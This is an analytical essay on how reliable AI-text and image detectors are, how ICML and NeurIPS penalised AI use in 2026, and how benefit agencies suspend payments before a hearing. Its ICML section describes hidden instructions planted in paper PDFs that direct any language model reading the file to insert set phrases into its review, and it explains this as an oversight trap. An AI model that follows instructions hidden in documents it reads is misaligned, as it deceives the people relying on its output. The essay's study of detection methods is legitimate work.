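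The formula doesn't give the size of TV, the distance between human and machine text, and no single figure fits all real writing. A schoolchild, a lawyer and a scientist writing in a second language produce different kinds of prose, and AI models also differ from one another. Schnell concludes that a good result for one pairing of writers and models is weak evidence about untested pairings. TV therefore has to be measured in each setting.

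### What tests on human writing found

The experiment that Schnell recounts, by Weixin Liang and colleagues, tested seven detectors on 91 essays that non-native speakers had written for TOEFL, a test of English. The average false-positive rate was 61.3%; 89 of the essays were flagged by at least one detector and 18 by all seven. When the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the essays' vocabulary, the average rate fell to 11.6%, even though the essays now contained changes made by AI.

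Liang and colleagues traced much of this to perplexity, a measure of how hard a text is for a language model to predict. Someone writing in a second language may use a narrower vocabulary and familiar constructions, which are easier to predict. The detectors did pick up predictable prose, but machine authorship is only one cause of it. By contrast, Jiang and colleagues built detectors solely for essays from the GRE, an American graduate admissions test. These detectors separated human from ChatGPT essays almost perfectly, with no sign of bias against non-native writers.

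The TOEFL result applies to detectors from 2023. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) tested newer ones on essays from applications to an American master's programme in public policy from 2020 to 2022. The last deadline fell one day after ChatGPT's release, so they treat every flag as a false positive. Each applicant wrote at least five essays of roughly 250 to 500 words. GPTZero, a commercial detector, labelled 0.1–0.3% of the essays as AI with high confidence, depending on the year, and Pangram labelled at most 0.1%.

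Those are rates per essay, but one flagged essay is enough to put an applicant under suspicion. Per applicant, the false-positive rates averaged 0.8% for GPTZero and 0.3% for Pangram. Both products have a "mixed" label for texts that combine human and AI writing. When the researchers counted that label as AI use, Pangram flagged 6.3% to 11.9% of applicants. Among 2,000 honest applicants, Pangram would wrongly flag about six on its "AI" label alone, and 126 to 238 if "mixed" also counted.

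Isley and colleagues found no evidence that false positives were more common among international applicants or people who had taken an English test. That is a clear change from 2023, though with so few errors to compare, they could have missed a modest difference. Before running the detectors, they also removed headers, essay prompts and formatting marks, which changed the label on 865 essays from AI to something else across all six years of applications. An admissions office that skipped this cleaning might get a much higher error rate from the same software.

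Karr and colleagues tested 642 published abstracts in chemistry, computer science, political science and theology. Neither Pangram nor GPTZero flagged any of the 306 from 2013–15, though with a sample of that size, the actual false-positive rate could plausibly be as high as about 1%. Of the 336 abstracts from 2023–25, Pangram flagged 14.9% and GPTZero 8.9%, but some of those authors may have used AI.

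The share of recent abstracts that Pangram flagged ranged from 2.1% in chemistry to 26.6% in theology. Karr and colleagues take this as a sign that detectors behave unevenly across fields, but greater AI use in recent theology abstracts would fit the data better. Pangram flagged none of the 74 older theology abstracts, and it should have flagged some of them if theologians' ordinary style set it off. Nobody has checked how the recent abstracts were written.

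Larger samples put tighter limits on a detector's error rate. Nakajima and Mizuno (2026), in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, tested the detector Pangram on 5,000 abstracts that the journal PNAS had published before ChatGPT. Pangram flagged one, so its true false-positive rate on such abstracts is very probably below 0.11%.

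Desai and colleagues compared Pangram 4.1 with general language models on 9,687 English documents that they trusted to be human-written. They drew on 24 public datasets of peer reviews, student essays, news, fiction and other writing. One author works for Pangram Labs, which sells the detector, but other groups have found similar results for Pangram.

| Human-written material | Detector | Flagged as AI |
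|---|---|---|
| Admissions essays, 2020–22 (Isley and colleagues) | Pangram, "AI" label only | up to 0.1% |
| The same essays | GPTZero, "AI" label with high confidence | 0.1–0.3% |
| Academic abstracts, 2013–15 (Karr and colleagues) | Pangram and GPTZero | 0 of 306 |
| PNAS abstracts, 2009–18 (Nakajima and Mizuno) | Pangram | 1 of 5,000 |
| Web pages, 2019–21 (Visokay and colleagues) | Pangram 4 | 2 of 20,100 |
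| English documents from public datasets (Desai and colleagues) | Pangram 4.1 | 0 of 9,687 |
| The same documents | Gemini 4 Carbon | 1 of 9,687 |
| The same documents | Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.10% each |
| The same documents | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 2.15% |

Pangram 4.1 and Gemini 4 Carbon each caught about 97% of the fully AI-generated texts, so they did not get their low false-positive rates by flagging almost nothing. Because recall can exceed the false-positive rate by at most the total variation distance (TV), Pangram's result implies a TV of at least about 0.97 for this collection. An ideal detector would then have an average error below 2%. People and current models evidently write differently enough to tell apart, at least when one or the other wrote the whole text.

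General-purpose models have quickly become better at identifying who wrote a document's prose. In a sample of 860 documents, GPT-4o, from August 2024, did so with 55% accuracy, compared with 94% for Claude Fable 5.2, from November 2026. General-purpose models can also be cheaper than specialised detectors. At standard prices, checking 1,000 documents cost $27 with GPT-6.1 Sol and $376 with Pangram.

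The near-zero rates depend on which documents the researchers counted. Desai and colleagues left out 2,002 documents labelled as human, including all those in languages other than English, because they suspected machine translation or mislabelled data. Including them raises Gemini 4 Carbon's false-positive rate from 0.01% to about 0.3%. Some of the extra flags may be correct, but the 0.01% rate does not measure the risk to people who write in other languages.

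The researchers also tested 1,000 news articles published after the models' release. The models flagged between 0.5% and 5% of those that Pangram classified as human-written. Nobody knows who wrote these articles, so the flagged ones could be false positives or AI text that Pangram missed.

### The problem of mixed authorship

All these rates are for texts that a person or a machine wrote alone. Many writers now draft a text themselves and have a language model polish it, and the published figures for such texts vary widely.

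Karr and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Flash each abstract and asked it to improve the prose. Pangram flagged 64% of the rewritten abstracts from 2013–15, and GPTZero flagged 38%. For the abstracts from 2023–25, Pangram flagged 80% and GPTZero 49%. The prompt required some changes and did not limit them to grammar, though Karr and colleagues call these edits light. When Gemini instead wrote new abstracts from the articles, Pangram flagged about 97% and GPTZero about 85%.

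Pangram flagged 64% of the AI-rewritten abstracts, and whether those flags are errors depends on the journal's rules. If the journal bans AI rewriting, the 64% is Pangram's recall, the share of violations it caught. If the journal permits AI polishing, the same flags are false positives against authors who followed the rules.

Studies and products differ on how much AI editing makes a human text count as AI-written. Desai and colleagues count any human text that a language model has edited, however lightly. In one of their datasets, the lightest edits changed a median of 2% of the words. Pangram applies an AI-assisted label only above a certain amount of editing, so the researchers did not score it on these texts. GPTZero's "AI" label includes human text that AI has rewritten.

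Detectors can give opposite answers about the same text. Visokay and colleagues tested 258 English texts that people had written together with language models, which typically supplied about three-quarters of the words. The freely available Pangram model flagged 94% of them, while Binoculars, a detector based on perplexity, flagged 34%. But in another test, the two caught almost equal shares of fully generated English text.

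*AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) reports that GPTZero classified as human 108 of 500 newspaper articles that Pangram had labelled as AI. For those 108 articles, whether an editor cleared the reporter would have depended on which detector they used.

A score of "98% AI" may look like the probability that a machine wrote the text, but Schnell notes that it could also be the share of sentences that look machine-made, or a rank within some reference collection. *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (2026) calculates a book's score as the percentage of its passages that Pangram labels as anything other than human-written, and counts a book above 25% as having substantial AI text. This is a sensible way to describe a book, but a score of 30% means that Pangram flagged 30% of the passages, not that there is a 30% chance that any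 AI was used.

Even a perfect detector of machine-made wording could not show who came up with the ideas. Desai and colleagues used 50 stories that people had written in their own words from an AI model's ideas. Pangram correctly judged the prose human in 96% of them, but that result would not tell a teacher whether students had broken a rule against taking ideas from AI. The general models also judged the ideas, with very uneven results. Claude Fable 5.2 recognised the AI ideas in 98% of the stories, and Gemini 4 Argon in 30%.

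### Are detectors unusable, or is detection solved?

Arguments against using detectors usually cite the TOEFL study or base rates. Schnell calculates that if 1% of essays are AI-written, only 16% of the flags from a detector with 95% recall and a 5% false-positive rate are correct. That is right, but the best products now have false-positive rates far below 5% on English prose. Pangram's was 0.02% on PNAS abstracts. At that rate, with 97% recall and the same base rate, about 98% of flags would be correct. At 0.11%, the upper limit for that test, 90% would be. Student essays may be harder to classify than abstracts, but a blanket claim that detectors are no better than guesswork is out of date.

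Detection is solved only for English text that AI wrote from start to finish, and only when the enforcer uses a leading product and treats only the "AI" label as a flag. It isn't solved for edited text. Even a detector with almost no false positives may miss most of the output of a newly released language model, as Pangram did in Nakajima and Mizuno's test. Turnitin, whose detector many universities use, reports a false-positive rate below 1% for documents but only below 4% for sentences, according to Pudasaini and colleagues, so the weaker figure applies when a teacher relies on one highlighted sentence.

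Small tests can make a detector seem more accurate than the evidence supports. In *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), Pangram and GPTZero made no errors on 200 human and 200 AI texts. That is encouraging, but a detector with a 1% false-positive rate would flag none of 200 human texts about 13% of the time.

Using a second detector can reduce or increase false positives, depending on how the enforcer combines the verdicts. Nakajima and Mizuno trained 23 detectors, one for each of 23 language models, and set each to flag 1% of human abstracts. When a flag from any one detector was enough, together they flagged 11.9% of human abstracts.

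Requiring two detectors to agree reduces false positives but also lowers recall. On 1.77 million English web pages from before 2022, Visokay and colleagues found that the open Pangram model and Binoculars both flagged the same page in only 5,278 cases, or 0.3%, almost exactly what independent errors would produce. On its own, the open Pangram model flagged roughly a tenth of such pages. Each detector caught about 72% of the AI texts in a standard test collection, and the reported correlation between their misses implies that both would catch only about 58%.

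Requiring several detectors to agree protects people only if the detectors fail for different reasons. In the TOEFL study, all seven detectors wrongly flagged the same 18 essays. If their errors had been independent, that number would have been about three at most. Several of the detectors relied on perplexity, so they tended to flag the same people's writing. An instructor who ran one of those essays through all seven would have had what looked like overwhelming proof against an innocent student.

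### Photographs

The evidence for image detectors is weaker. In *Leading AI Image Detection Tools Mislead Online Users*, Blachez, Rubinson and Chomnalez (2026) tested five tools for NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation. They took 15 authentic images related to the Iran war from news agencies, newspapers and satellite imagery, and used AI to edit each one in two ways. The light edit improved the lighting and blurred the background, while the heavy edit changed the image's meaning, for example by adding a missile strike. They used the free or cheapest version of each tool and counted a score of 50% or more as a verdict of AI.

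| Tool | Real photos flagged (of 15) | Light edits flagged (of 15) | Heavy edits flagged (of 15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScamAI | 6 | 14 | 12 |
| ZeroGPT | 3 | 12 | 14 |
| AI or Not | 1 | 13 | 15 |
| Hive | 0 | 4 | 9 or 11 |
| Sightengine | 0 | 4 | 5 |

NewsGuard reports Hive's result for heavy edits as both nine of 15 and 73.33%, but 73.33% would be 11 of 15. Overall, the tools flagged 10 of 75 authentic images, or 13%. These figures are rough because there were only 15 images per tool, and even a tool with no false positives here could have a true rate as high as 18%. War photos may also be harder to classify than most. ZeroGPT's chief executive told NewsGuard that resizing, compression, blur and unusual lighting can all cause false flags, and that images from conflict zones often have several of these features.

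The two tools that cleared every real photo also caught the fewest heavy edits. A high threshold for flagging images could explain this, but so could a different definition of AI use. Sightengine's founder said its basic model is meant to flag images that are fully generated or heavily edited. ScamAI's co-founder said his company's model counts any AI filter as manipulation. By that definition, the model was correct to flag 14 of the 15 light edits. But a news editor using it to check whether the pictured event had happened would have reached the wrong conclusion about nearly all of those 15 images.

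One such mistake has already spread widely. After false rumours that the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, had been killed or maimed, he posted a video of himself in a café. Social media users ran it through the detector Hive, which gave a 96.9% probability that it was AI-generated, and presented the result as proof of his death. NewsGuard confirmed that the video was authentic by comparing it with other footage of the café. A filter or light edit had apparently blurred the background and triggered the detector. The Star reports that the tactic of dismissing real material as fake is known as the "liar's dividend". Unreliable detectors make this tactic easier.

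NewsGuard based its conclusion on evidence from outside the video, and photographers can offer similar evidence when someone doubts their work. According to PhotoWorkout, World Press Photo asks for the original camera file and the frames taken before and after. But PhotoWorkout also notes that most photographers don't have these ready for every shot, especially for phone pictures and older work, so requiring them from everyone would penalise honest people for poor record-keeping.

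## Turning a detector's score into a penalty at two research conferences

In the first half of 2026, two leading machine-learning conferences rejected papers in bulk over the use of AI, and both published their methods. ICML, the International Conference on Machine Learning, penalised people who had used language models to review other researchers' papers. NeurIPS, the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems, penalised authors in its position paper track, which takes papers that argue for a viewpoint, because AI appeared to have written much of their text. Both used desk rejection, which means rejecting a paper without judging its merits. This penalty is severe because conference papers in the field often count for as much as journal articles.

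### ICML's planted phrases

Researchers disagree about whether reviewers should use AI at all, so ICML adopted two policies. Policy A banned language models at every stage of reviewing, apart from inadvertent use in tools such as web search and grammar checkers. Policy B let reviewers use them to understand a paper and to polish a review, but not to judge the paper or draft the review. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports that authors insisted on Policy A for 29% of main-track papers. Of the reviewers who stated a preference, 16% wanted Policy A, 34% wanted Policy B and half would accept either.

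ICML told each reviewer which policy to follow and warned in advance that a breach could get the reviewer's own papers rejected. In *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, the conference's chairs, Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026), add that everyone under Policy A had chosen it or agreed to accept it. Kim and colleagues mention one group with less choice, 486 reviewers who joined during the reviewing period and had to follow Policy A.

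To catch violations, ICML hid an instruction in the PDF of every submitted paper for any language model reading the file to include two specific phrases in its review. The organisers built a dictionary of 170,000 phrases and drew two at random for each paper. When a Policy A review was flagged for containing the phrases, a person checked that the reviewer wasn't just pointing out the hidden text.

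ICML took the method from Rao, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews*, who wanted a test whose error rate would not depend on how people write, so that errors would not keep falling on the same honest reviewers. With planted phrases, the organisers supply the randomness themselves. Suppose their list has D phrases and a human-written review happens to contain k of them. The organisers drew the planted phrase without regard to the review, so the chance that it is one of those k is:

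chance of a false flag = k / D

Adding up these chances for all n reviews gives an upper limit on the family-wise error rate, the probability of even one false flag in the whole conference:

family-wise error rate ≤ (k₁ + k₂ + … + kₙ) / D

If the total is above the organisers' tolerance, they set aside some reviews or phrases until it is low enough. They do this before looking up which phrase they planted in which paper.

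Rao and colleagues tried this on 28,028 reviews from another conference, ICLR 2024, that contained no planted phrases. In one version, the phrase was an invented citation combining a common surname and a year, with 109,989 possible combinations. Reviews contained an average of 0.025 of these combinations by coincidence, so the family-wise error rate was at most about 0.6%. The test flagged none of the original reviews and caught all 100 AI-written reviews that the researchers had mixed in.

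A short list works much worse. When the planted phrase came from a list of 1,000 rare technical terms, the average review already contained almost five of those terms, and the test for single reviews wrongly flagged more than 130 reviews, or about 0.5%. Controlling the family-wise error rate removed those false flags, but the test then caught almost none of the AI-written reviews.

Planting two phrases makes a chance match far less likely. If a human-written review contained ten of ICML's 170,000 phrases, the chance that both planted phrases were among them would be about one in 320 million. Even if all of ICML's roughly 80,000 reviews contained ten of the phrases, and a flag required both planted ones, the chance of even one false flag would be about one in 4,000. Agarwal and colleagues calculated a chance of one in 10,000 for the reviews under Policy A.

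### What the guarantee leaves out

The one-in-10,000 figure covers only coincidence. It leaves out human reviewers who see the planted phrases, as some do. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) reports that NeurIPS also hid instructions in papers to catch reviewers using AI. Sören Auer, a computer scientist, could see some of them because he converts PDFs into Word files. He initially rejected one paper because he assumed its authors had planted the text, then withdrew his objection after finding hidden prompts in a second paper.

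An honest reviewer thus came close to penalising innocent authors for something the organisers had done. Such a mistake can be serious, because under ICML's *Peer-review Ethics*, authors who hide instructions for AI reviewers can lose all their submissions. NeurIPS told reviewers who noticed the prompts not to penalise the papers, but Auer thinks reviewers who never asked about them may have rejected other papers.

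Auer also objected that a trap treats reviewers as suspects and damages the trust that peer review needs. Nihar Shah, ICML's scientific integrity chair and one of the method's inventors, replied that researchers had shown "overwhelming support" because they were tired of reviews pasted from AI.

ICML's statistical guarantee may not apply to NeurIPS. The planted phrases that The Transmitter quotes include "The claims of the paper", which any reviewer might write. Another reviewer, Sara Atito, found the same prompt in all four of her papers. Shah shared his method with NeurIPS, so the organisers may have used safeguards that they won't discuss. But if they relied on a few stock phrases, NeurIPS lacked the random draw that protects human reviewers at ICML.

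### Few false flags and many misses

ICML found violations by 506 reviewers in 795 reviews, about 1% of the total. It deleted those reviews and removed 51 people from the reviewer pool because more than half of their reviews had been flagged. It also rejected 497 papers, about 2% of submissions.

The rejections follow from what ICML calls reciprocal reviewing. Unless a paper is exempt, its authors must nominate a qualified co-author to review other people's work, with a planned load of five or six papers. If the reviewer nominated for a paper broke Policy A, ICML rejected that paper.

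In the original version of the chairs' post, Agarwal and colleagues attributed the 497 papers to 506 reciprocal reviewers. They corrected the number of reviewers to 398 on 26 March. ICML flagged 506 reviewers in total, but 108 of them were not reciprocal reviewers for any active submission. The 497 papers outnumber the 398 reviewers because several papers could nominate the same person.

Many violators escaped detection. In an anonymous survey after the conference, 22.5% of the reviewers under Policy A told Kim and colleagues that they had used a language model anyway. Based on stated preferences, between 3,200 and 11,600 main-track reviewers worked under Policy A, so the 506 caught were between 4% and 16% of them. The trap could catch only reviewers who gave the PDF to a model and kept the planted phrases in the review, not those who pasted in only their own draft for polishing. The trap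 was also publicly known for almost the whole review period.

A text detector would have produced far more accusations. When Kim and colleagues ran Pangram on the reviews, it classified only 52% of those written under Policy A as human-written. Some of the other 48% may come from reviewers who hid their AI use even in an anonymous survey, and some from honest reviewers whose grammar checkers rewrote their sentences. Pangram's label can't separate the two groups. ICML accepted many false negatives to keep false positives very rare, which is the right choice when the penalty is this heavy.

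The planted phrases also show that a model processed the paper and supplied text for the review, both of which Policy A banned. Under Policy B they would prove much less, because a reviewer was allowed to load the paper into a model and have it polish the review. ICML acted only on Policy A reviews.

It is less clear how much damage the violations did. Kim and colleagues ran a randomised trial that put some papers and reviewers under Policy A and others under Policy B. Acceptance rates were 27.0% and 26.5%, and average scores were almost identical. The trial compared a ban with limited permission, so it doesn't show that a review copied straight from a chatbot is harmless. But ICML made no finding that the flagged reviews were bad, and justified the penalty on the grounds that the reviewers had broken their promise.

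### NeurIPS's text windows

The NeurIPS position track had to infer AI use from finished papers. It required people to have substantially written each paper, with AI used only for "copy-editing or similar peripheral changes". Authors had to declare how they had used AI and attest that they had complied.

In a post of 2 June, NeurIPS (2026) describes how the track's chairs screened 969 submissions with Pangram. The software splits a paper into windows of about 250 to 350 words, estimates the probability that each contains AI-generated text, and flags those above 75%. A paper's score is the share of its windows flagged. At this threshold, 28.2% of the papers scored 100%.

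The chairs worried that a small amount of AI text could cause Pangram to flag a long window. If every 300-word window of a paper contained one 100-word AI passage, Pangram might flag every window and score the paper 100%. With 100-word windows, it might flag only a third. The chairs reran the software with shorter windows and also tested each setting on ten papers they had generated with ChatGPT.

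| Window length | Submissions scoring at least 50% | At least 90% | 100% | Average score of the ten ChatGPT papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250–350 words | 70.5% | 42.7% | 28.2% | 100% |
| About 100 words | 62.3% | 12.7% | 2.2% | 91% |

Shortening the detector's window to 100 words moved about 290 papers below the 90% line. Part of the drop comes from lost recall, since a shorter window gives the detector less text to judge. Only seven of the ten ChatGPT papers still scored at least 90% with 100-word windows. But if all the submissions above the line had been like those ten, about 30% of the track would have stayed above it, and only 12.7% did. Many of the papers that dropped out probably mixed human and AI writing, although text from AI models other than ChatGPT could have had the same effect.

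The chairs chose the 100-word windows, which favoured authors, and then set these rules:

| Score | Further condition | Outcome | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 90% | None | Rejected, no ordinary appeal | 77 |
| At least 80% | An author submitted several solo papers, at least one of them scoring this high, or an author had another desk rejection | Rejected, no ordinary appeal | 79 |
| At least 50% | The authors declared no AI use or made no declaration | Rejected, no ordinary appeal | 22 |
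| 80% to under 90% | None | Asked for proof, rejected without it | 123 |

In total, NeurIPS rejected 178 papers, 18.4% of the track, and asked the authors of another 123 for proof. The published numbers don't quite fit together. If 12.7% of the papers scored at least 90%, that is about 123 papers, and the first rule should have covered them all, yet its row has only 77. The other 46 may be counted in the second and third rows because they also met those conditions, but the post doesn't explain the gap. (The 123 papers in the last row are a different group, with scores below 90%.)

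### How far the validation reaches

As a control, the chairs ran Pangram on 159 papers from FAccT 2022, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing held before ChatGPT's release. All scored below 50%. If the false-positive rate were f, the chance of no false positives in 159 human-written papers would be (1 − f)^159. That chance falls to 5% when f is about 1.9%, so the test rules out only rates above that, at 95% confidence.

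At a rate of 1.9%, Pangram would still wrongly flag about 18 of the 969 submissions if people had written all of them. It gave 273 a score of 100%, so detector error on purely human text can't explain most of those scores. The tests on thousands of human-written abstracts and other documents support this conclusion.

The control has other weaknesses. Its papers had passed peer review at another conference, while the track's were raw submissions. People may also have picked up writing habits from chatbots since 2022. The chairs report the control's results only for the long windows, although they based the penalties on the short ones.

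The larger uncertainty is how often Pangram flags authors who wrote their own papers and used AI within the rules. To test this, the chairs took one 100-word passage from each of ten FAccT papers and had GPT-5.5 make several kinds of edits. They classed proofreading and light copy-editing as clearly permissible, and heavy line editing, restructuring and translation among the borderline cases. NeurIPS reports that Pangram flagged none of the permissible uses, but it isn't clear whether that includes the borderline ones. With no flags in ten passages, the true flag rate for any one use could be as high as 26%.

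The clean result for light copy-editing is compatible with the high flag rates that Karr and colleagues found, because they asked a model to improve whole abstracts, which invited more rewriting. The two tests suggest that Pangram passes corrections but often flags a thorough polish. The NeurIPS rule is vague about that kind of polishing, and the chairs themselves called its terms "inherently ambiguous". An author who wrote a paper in Chinese and had a model translate it might reasonably have thought the rule allowed this.

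Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia (2026), in *Policy-Conditioned AI-Use Detection*, argue that detectors measure the wrong thing for such decisions. Most conferences allow a reviewer to write a full assessment and have a model correct the English, but forbid pasting a confidential paper into a consumer chatbot, even if the reviewer writes every word of the review. Yet a text detector will rate the model-corrected review as more likely to be AI-written.

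Their base-rate argument assumes violations are rare, so it doesn't fit the position track, where AI-written papers were common. Their point about calibration is a better criticism of NeurIPS. They want organisers to decide, before seeing any cases, what rate of false accusations to tolerate, and to test the detector against that rate on permitted uses. The NeurIPS chairs never stated a tolerated rate, and they chose their window size after looking at the scores. Their choice happened to be lenient, but the procedure didn't guarantee that.

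#### Evidence that depends on the same detector

NeurIPS added other evidence to the scores, but some of it is circular. An author who truthfully declared no AI use faced rejection at a score of 50%, while one who admitted some use faced no penalty below 80%. The rule treats a high score as a sign that the author's denial was a lie, which is justified only if the score is right. When Pangram gives an honest author a wrongly high score, the rule counts a true denial against them.

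The condition about other desk rejections has a similar flaw. If Pangram mistakes one person's style for AI writing, it can make the same error on two of their papers, which can look like a pattern of misconduct. A rejection for an unrelated reason would be independent of the detector, but would be little evidence of AI use.

For its 2026 conference, the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) let authors use language models if they disclosed it. ICLR ran detectors to find papers and reviews worth a closer look, and said it would act only if an area chair or senior area chair found concrete evidence, such as invented references or false claims. Invented references are good corroboration because anyone can check them without a detector. But this approach misses polished AI-written papers with sound references, and a position paper may contain few checkable errors. ICLR's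 approach would therefore have been hard to apply to a rule like the one at NeurIPS, which forbids AI writing even when the result is accurate.

### Who carries the burden of proof

ICML took on the burden of proof. It planted hidden text, calculated the chance of a false match and had a person check every flag before acting. The chairs' post describes no appeal, although some reviewers wrote in to admit the violation. An appeal would still have been useful because the calculation can't rule out causes other than coincidence. For instance, a reviewer might have seen the hidden text and copied a phrase without comment.

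NeurIPS shifted the burden of proof to 123 groups of authors. Its chairs reasoned that authors who use AI heavily but responsibly often look the same as authors who break the rule, and that the research community shouldn't have to do the work of telling them apart. They argued that heavy users should keep records of how they worked. This is fair to heavy users, because they chose a method that obscures their own contribution and can document that contribution with less effort than a volunteer reviewer would need to reconstruct it.

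The NeurIPS process gives much weaker protection to an author whom the detector has misjudged. NeurIPS asked for a link to an online copy of the paper with its version history, and for three points in that history: one before the AI edits, one just after the most substantial ones, and the submitted paper. Authors then had to show that the AI edits had added no new substance and that people had checked the result. Someone who never used AI has no such edits to point to. The chairs allowed "well-motivated equivalents", so such an author could presumably offer ordinary drafts, if any existed.

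The submission rules also did not tell authors to keep a version history. They required a declaration and an attestation. NeurIPS first asked for an audit trail in the June post, 13 days before the 15 June deadline. Authors who had written in an online editor could export their history, but those who had saved over a single file on a laptop had none. The chairs expect audit trails to become standard, and asking for them is fairer if authors know about the requirement before they start writing.

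If a conference sets its thresholds by how much harm a mistake would do, it can justify asking for proof at a lower probability of guilt than it would need to reject a paper, but only if innocent authors can provide that proof. An author without drafts can't, so the request only delays the rejection by two weeks.

The 178 authors or groups whose papers NeurIPS rejected outright didn't get even that chance. The evidence against most of them was stronger, but the chairs were already prepared to read 123 sets of documents. Hearing the rest would have added at most 178 more, and probably fewer, since violators would have had little to submit. It would also have helped show how often the most severe penalty was applied in error. The post came out before the appeal deadline, so it doesn't include outcomes for the 123 either.

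A version history is also imperfect evidence of guilt or innocence. It can show that a paper grew over weeks from notes into paragraphs, which is hard to explain if a model wrote it in one go. But a person can retype a model's output over several evenings, and an honest writer who drafts elsewhere and pastes in sections leaves a history that looks suspicious. Notes, correspondence with co-authors and a conversation about the paper's argument can help in such cases.

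Relying on inference also means that a violator's chance of being caught depends on which AI model they used. In tests by Nakajima and Mizuno, Pangram labelled between 26% and 45% of AI-rewritten abstracts as fully human-written, depending on the field, and the rate varied strongly with the model. Authors who admitted using AI and kept no drafts could therefore lose their papers while others who broke the same rule with a different model went unnoticed.

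### Penalties for co-authors

Desk rejection falls on a paper, and most papers have several authors. ICML had 76,159 authors for 24,661 papers, so the average paper had at least three. If the 497 rejected papers were typical, the penalty took away at least 1,000 author places held by someone other than the nominated reviewer. (Some of those people may have lost more than one paper.)

The case for this penalty is that reviewing was a duty attached to the paper. The authors nominated one of themselves to do it, and ICML had announced that a reviewer who failed in this duty could lose all their papers. The penalty also gave nominated reviewers a reason to take the work seriously. The 108 flagged reviewers who were not reciprocal reviewers for an active submission lost no papers under this rule, but ICML removed their reviews and dropped some of them from the reviewer pool.

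However, co-authors could do almost nothing to prevent the violation. Reviews are confidential, and ICML showed each reviewer's assigned policy only to that reviewer, so a doctoral student on the paper had no official way to learn that a colleague was under the ban or had broken it. ICML could easily have told all authors which policy their nominated reviewer had to follow, giving them a chance to remind that person.

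ICML could penalize individuals. It removed the worst offenders from the reviewer pool, and its ethics rules let it record violators' names and share them with other conferences and journals on request. Banning violators from submitting the following year would also have been more precise than the collective penalty, but it would have come later and done less to deter someone with no plans to submit again. If ICML keeps the collective penalty, it could exempt a paper when its other authors show that they didn't know about the violation and take over the reviewing duty.

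At NeurIPS, a penalty can carry over from one paper to another that shares an author. Suppose two papers each score 85%. The first paper's authors get a chance to submit their drafts. The second paper has a co-author whose separate paper NeurIPS has already rejected, so its authors get no ordinary appeal, even if that person wrote none of the suspect text. The rule treats one author's record as evidence about everyone on the paper, and it denies the others an appeal in which they could have shown who wrote what.

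## Penalties imposed before a hearing in benefit-fraud detection

An agency that suspects someone of claiming a benefit wrongly can stop the payments and then investigate, or keep paying while it investigates. Stopping first limits the loss when the suspicion is correct and gives the claimant a strong reason to answer, while continuing to pay protects people suspected by mistake. NeurIPS faced a similar choice when it rejected 178 papers outright and requested proof for 123 others. Wrongly stopping benefits is harder to repair than wrongly rejecting a paper, because back pay in December does not undo a missed rent payment in October.

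### Two American cases on timing

By 1968 New York City gave welfare recipients seven days' notice before it ended their payments. They could send a written statement to a senior official, but they could speak to a decision-maker only at a hearing after the payments had stopped. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that this violated due process. Before ending payments, the city had to give recipients notice with reasons, let them speak, question witnesses and bring a lawyer, and have an impartial person decide the case based on the evidence.

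The majority's main reason was that people on welfare have nothing else to live on. A mistaken cut-off could take away "the very means by which to live while he waits", and someone struggling to find food would also struggle to fight a bureaucracy. Justice Black objected in dissent that the government would have to keep paying people it believed were cheating, many of whom could never repay the money. The majority accepted that the government would probably not recover these payments, but thought that prompt hearings could limit the loss.

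Six years later the Court allowed a lighter procedure for disability benefits. A state agency had sent a disabled worker named Eldridge a questionnaire, consulted his doctors, and written to him that it had tentatively found he had recovered. He replied, the agency disagreed, and his payments stopped. He argued that he should have had a hearing like the one in *Goldberg* before they stopped.

Powell (1976), in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, wrote for the Court that the answer generally depends on three factors:

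1. the private interest that the decision affects;
2. the risk that the existing procedure will take it away by mistake, and the probable value of additional safeguards;
3. the government's interest, including the cost of those safeguards.

Eldridge lost under this test. Because disability benefits do not depend on poverty, Powell expected that a disabled worker would usually need the money less than a welfare recipient, though he conceded that a wrongly terminated claimant could wait over a year for a final decision. Eligibility decisions relied mainly on medical reports, which work well as written evidence. Reversal rates were inconclusive. They ranged from 58.6% of one group of appealed decisions to 3.3% overall, and a reversal did not show that the original decision was careless, because claimants could bring new evidence on appeal.

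In both cases the agency let people answer before it stopped payments. The Court disagreed with New York only about whether a written answer was enough. Neither case approved a procedure in which an agency first tells people about a problem in a letter saying their payments have stopped.

### Matching flights with Child Benefit in the UK

HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the British tax authority, used that procedure in 2025. It pays Child Benefit to about 6.9 million families, who generally must live in the UK. HMRC may have no contact with a family between a child's birth and sixteenth birthday, so payments to someone who has emigrated can continue for years.

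*HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), a report by the UK's public spending watchdog, the National Audit Office, describes how HMRC tried to find these families. In a 2024 pilot, HMRC sent the names, birth dates, addresses and National Insurance numbers of 200,000 randomly chosen claimants to the Home Office, the interior ministry. The Home Office compared them with airline records and identified 4,262 people who appeared to have been out of the country for at least 12 weeks.

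The airline records list passengers before they travel, so a traveller who cancelled at the last moment could look like an emigrant. The Detail's *'Disastrous' anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume* mentions a family whose child had a seizure at the departure gate. The match used only flight records, so someone who flew out and came home by ferry or through the Channel Tunnel also seemed never to have returned, as did people from Northern Ireland who flew back to Dublin and crossed the land border.

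HMRC knew the data had gaps. In the pilot, experienced staff checked Pay As You Earn (PAYE), the payroll tax system, for signs of continuing UK employment and dropped 527 people from the investigation before contacting them. HMRC then suspended payments to the other 3,656 and asked them for proof of residence. It found 61% of them ineligible.

The first full rollout began in August 2025. HMRC had planned to use experienced compliance staff, but they were not available in time, and it judged the payroll check too complicated for their temporary replacements. It therefore moved the check to the end of the process, after payments had stopped. By October it had suspended payments to 23,794 claimants.

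HMRC told the auditors that it used no automated decision-making, because staff opened each enquiry and suspended each payment. But software had picked out the suspects, and the human step added little protection because the temporary staff had no payroll check to identify wrong matches.

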